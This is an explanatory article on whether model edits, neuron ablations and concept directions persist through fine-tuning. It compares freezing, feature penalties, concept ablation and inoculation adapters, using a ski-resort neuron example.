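Full fine-tuning lowered the success rate by an average of 38% of its original value across all the edits to these models on the same set of questions. The average doesn't predict the loss in any one model well, since GPT-J lost less than 5% and Llama 2 lost 74%. In GPT-J, adapters lowered the success rate more than full fine-tuning did. Large batches of edits could also be more fragile. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, training adapters reduced success from 96.6% to 66.5%.

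Fine-tuning may erase an edit more easily than something the model learned in its original training. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL could already recall. After editing, the model still recalled about 80% of the original facts, and fine-tuning hardly changed that figure. It usually retained the edited facts less well, although with one editing method, MALMEN, it retained them about as well as the original facts on three of the four fine-tuning tasks.

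The model's confidence did not predict which facts would survive fine-tuning. In one set of tests, the original facts survived better than the edited answers, even though they started with a probability of about 60% and the edited answers started above 99%. Wen and Zhang suggest that facts from pretraining are more robust because the model learned them from many different sentences and stores them across more layers. By that reasoning, the ability to recognise ski resorts should outlast a typical edit, but it could remain even if its twenty neurons stop being necessary.

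#### The old answer doesn't always return

When an edit fades, the model may not return to its original answer. In the Windows Mobile example, the model first gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.258, and the edit raised "Apple" to 0.992. After two epochs of fine-tuning on web text, the most likely answers were "Intel" at 0.247, "Nokia" at 0.147 and "Google" at 0.08, so neither "Apple" nor "Microsoft" was in the top three. Cheng and colleagues found cases where the original answer returned and cases where it didn't. When asked where a television programme was created, the model went back to its original answer, "India". When asked where a man had worked, it changed from the edited answer, "Philadelphia", to "London", although its original answer was "Paris".

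Wen and Zhang filtered the training text so that it wouldn't teach the model either answer, while Lo and colleagues retrained their models on the task they had damaged. The studies differ in many other ways, but the training data are a likely reason one ability returned quickly and the other didn't.

If the engineer deletes the ski neurons and the company then trains the network on photographs of beaches and hotels, those photographs provide no training signal for relearning the ski label. But if another company receives the network and trains it on labelled ski photographs, she should expect the network to relearn the label.

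### Freezing part of the network

Preserving a feature raises the opposite problem. The most direct approach is to stop some of the weights from changing.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization*, used this approach on an image-captioning network that first learned 19 object classes and then five more, one at a time. They mapped which parts of an image supported the network's output before and after it learned the new classes. The maps changed most sharply in the third of the five blocks in ResNet-50, which processes the image. The researchers therefore froze the two blocks before it, a method they call critical freezing.

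The table lists CIDEr scores, which compare a caption with human-written ones and give more weight to informative words. Learning without Forgetting is an older method that uses the old network's outputs to guide the new one.

| Method | Earlier classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9 | 17.9 |
| Freezing the whole image network | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Critical freezing | 9.5 | 26.1 |
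| Learning without Forgetting | 9.7 | 16.1 |

Freezing the first two blocks nearly doubled the score on earlier classes and improved learning of the new ones. Freezing all five helped much less. But the comparison doesn't include the network's score before it learned the new classes, so we can't tell how much of its original ability survived.

Critical freezing protects general detectors in the early layers, such as those for outlines. It would leave the twenty ski neurons free to change, because they are in the last convolutional layer. An index still identifies the same neuron after fine-tuning, but the neuron's role may have changed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a filter with the same index might detect eyes in the old network and faces in the new one, so they matched filters by their maps instead.

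#### Why frozen weights don't fix a role

Suppose the engineer freezes only the weights of the twenty neurons. Each neuron computes

$$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is its input from the layer before, and $w$ and $b$ are its frozen weights and bias. The rule for turning inputs into an activation can no longer change, but the inputs can. Imagine a neuron that adds one input for white surfaces to another for steep slopes and becomes active when both are high. If training changes the earlier layers so that the first input also responds to pale sand, the frozen neuron will start to respond to dunes.

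The layers that receive the neuron's output can change too. They may give it less weight, or use it to support a label for winter holidays instead. Even if the path from the neuron to the ski label stayed the same, other neurons could also learn to respond to ski resorts. Ablating the twenty neurons would then do less damage, even though they had not changed. Freezing can therefore preserve an ability without keeping particular neurons necessary for it.

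Cheng and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned only the layers that did not contain the edits. The edits' success rate still fell from 96% to 72%. When they fine-tuned only the edited layers, it fell to 66%. The rate in a model with no edits was 20%.

Surprisingly, success was 98% after they fine-tuned every layer. They suggest that each layer has to change more when fewer layers share the training. But in their main results, success after fine-tuning every layer was only 48% to 66% with the same model, method and number of edits. Different training settings may explain the difference, so the finding that training every layer is safest needs confirmation.

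Wen and Zhang found that freezing did help. They edited the first of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, then fine-tuned only the layers after the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th. The more layers they froze, the better the edits survived, and with the first 40 frozen, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. This design kept the edited layer's inputs fixed, along with most of the layers that receive its output. Cheng and colleagues froze only the edited layers, which could explain the different results, though the studies also used different models and editing methods.

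With fewer layers to train, the model needed more epochs to reach the same performance on the new data. If edits occupy many layers, the method leaves too few layers for training.

In VGG-16, the engineer would have to freeze all 13 convolutional layers to guarantee that the ski neurons respond to every photograph as before. Only the three fully connected layers could then learn, and changes to them could still alter how the network uses the ski neurons. She could instead add a second set of fully connected layers for the company's new classes and leave the old set unchanged. That would preserve the ski label and its dependence on the twenty neurons exactly, but the network would be larger and could learn new classes only from its existing features.

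### Penalising changes in features

A gentler method lets every weight change but adds a cost when the network's activations move away from their original values. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, train on the objective

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi(x_i) - \Phi_0(x_i) \rVert^2$$

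$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\Phi(x_i)$ is a list of activations from several layers for image $x_i$, and $\Phi_0(x_i)$ is the same list from the original network. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An activation that moves from 3 to 5 adds 4 to the squared distance, while one that moves from 3 to 3.1 adds 0.01.

They tested this on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, by fine-tuning it separately on each of ten image tasks. After each run, they trained a new linear classifier on the network's features for every other task and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original features. The table shows the results of two runs and also includes an older method that penalises changes in the weights. All three methods began with an output layer already trained on the new task.

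| Method | Accuracy on traffic signs (%) | Average change on other tasks (points) | Accuracy on house numbers (%) | Average change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.5 | −0.9 | 97.5 | −8.7 |
| Penalty on weights | 95.0 | +1.2 | 96.5 | −2.1 |
| Penalty on features | 97.8 | +1.3 | 97.0 | −0.3 |

The feature penalty preserved other tasks best in eight of the ten runs. It also improved average accuracy on those tasks in eight runs. In two runs, it lowered accuracy on the new task by less than a point. Penalising changes to the weights lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 3.5 points, probably because two networks can have quite different weights and still compute similar features. Keeping only the last layer's features close to the original was not effective.

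The penalty may also make functions less likely to move between neurons. It compares activations one coordinate at a time, so it would penalize moving a signal from one coordinate to another even if the outputs stayed the same. But Mukhoti and colleagues measured accuracy with a freshly trained readout, which doesn't test whether the network still depends on the same neurons.

The method applies its penalty only to the new photographs, so it needs no old ones. When the researchers fine-tuned on satellite images, features for traffic signs and ordinary objects also stayed close to their original values. Still, the engineer would be wise to include some photographs of ski resorts if she has them, because a neuron that doesn't respond to any of the beach photographs adds nothing to the penalty until it starts to respond. She would also need the original network's activations for every training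 image, which takes extra computing or storage.

### Keeping an unwanted concept out of training

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to stop a language model from learning an unwanted behaviour along with a wanted one. It requires a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the model's activations, that represents the unwanted concept. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, the method replaces each activation vector $h$ during training with

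$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Suppose the concept is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 in that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction. The method applies the same projection to the gradients, so training can't reduce the loss by using the concept.

Projecting out a concept's direction during training keeps the model from building new behaviour on that concept. The model still has the concept when training ends and the projection is removed. If the engineer projected out the ski direction while training on holiday photographs, the model couldn't learn to rely on it for the new labels, but the old ski label might still work.

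*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others in nine experiments. Each training set taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait, so a method couldn't do well by preventing all learning. In one experiment, the data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general.

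On average, other methods better balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one. The best were the researchers' own inoculation adapters, which work in nearly the opposite way. The researchers first train a separate adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attach it with its weights frozen while the model learns the task, then remove it. Because the adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it.

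The results varied a lot between experiments, and the confidence intervals for the averages were wide. Riché and colleagues were also testing a rival to concept ablation, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. In three experiments where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which involves requesting the trait in prompts during training and dropping the request afterwards.

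The main drawback of concept ablation is that it also weakens wanted concepts whose directions overlap with the unwanted one. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the projection removes 0.6², or 36%, of the wanted concept's signal. A direction for ski resorts probably overlaps with one for snow, so blocking the ski resort direction could make other snowy scenes, such as Christmas markets, harder to learn.

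### Retesting after each fine-tuning run

None of these methods guarantees that an old list of necessary neurons stays correct, so the engineer needs to repeat the protocol described earlier after any further training. She checks the network's behaviour, ablates the original set, compares the effect with that of ablating fresh random sets, and then selects a new set. To do this, she needs to save the network, the original set, the test photographs and the exact ablation settings before each training run. Lo and colleagues found that place names moved to earlier layers, so her new search should also cover layers before the last convolutional one, with random sets drawn from whichever layers she tests.

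The behaviour check should cover individual photographs as well as totals. If the model's answers change from right to wrong on ten ski photographs and from wrong to right on eight others, accuracy on 100 photographs falls by only two points although 18 answers have changed. Cheng and colleagues found edits that failed at first but began to work after fine-tuning on unrelated data, including one meant to make the model name French as the native language of Symeon of Polotsk.

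With 99 random sets, the original set and the reselected set, she has 101 ablations to run. On 1,000 photographs, that is about 100,000 classifications, which take much less computation than training the network. The search for new neurons may take longer. A prediction from a brief trial run could help her choose where to start, but it can't replace the search.

What she does next depends on the result and on her aim.

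| Result after fine-tuning | To remove the label | To preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The original set is still necessary | Delete the original set | Keep protecting these neurons |
| Only the reselected set is necessary | Delete the reselected set, if other classes don't suffer | Protect the reselected set instead |
| The class works, but no small set is clearly necessary | Use another method, such as removing the label from the output layer | Monitor accuracy rather than particular neurons |
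| The network no longer recognises the class | Test how quickly it relearns the class | Return to the saved network or retrain with old photographs |

The relearning test, which Jain and colleagues used for counting, is worth running even when deletion seems to have worked. Someone who has tried to remove a network's ski-resort class can retrain a copy of the network on a few labelled ski photographs and compare its progress with that of a similar network that never learned the class. If the copy learns much faster, it has probably kept useful parts of the old ability. Removing only the output label would fail this test, because the hidden neurons that recognise ski resorts would remain and the copy could quickly relearn the class.

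### Following a subspace instead of neurons

The engineer could also look for the directions in the layer's 512 activations that distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, instead of listing neurons. She would ablate the subspace they span with the projection that concept ablation fine-tuning uses. This would still remove a signal that moved from one neuron to another, provided the subspace included both. The approach is attractive because the neurons that respond to a construct can keep changing while a probe still identifies it, as happened in Wilam's code model.

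But directions can also change. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and in a public version that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning. In the original model, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question separated 400 examples almost perfectly. A probe trained on the later version separated them perfectly. Yet the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged only 0.453 across all 28 layers.

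The old and new directions had a cosine of 0.453. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the old direction was still related to the new one. But if the later model used only the new direction, ablating the old one would remove 0.453², or 21%, of the signal. Saving a single direction could therefore have the same problem as saving a list of neurons.

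The direction's perfect separation may partly reflect vocabulary, because a classifier that used only the words in the questions was right 96% of the time. Nabi didn't ablate either direction, and the results don't show whether the model uses them to reason or recall facts.

A subspace with several dimensions might be more robust to such rotation. If the engineer keeps the same subspace throughout, she assumes that the function stays inside it during fine-tuning. If she finds a new one each time, she assumes that the directions that best separate ski resorts are the ones the network uses. There is little direct evidence for either assumption. She could test them by ablating the old and new subspaces in the fine-tuned network and comparing the damage with that from ablating random subspaces of the same size.
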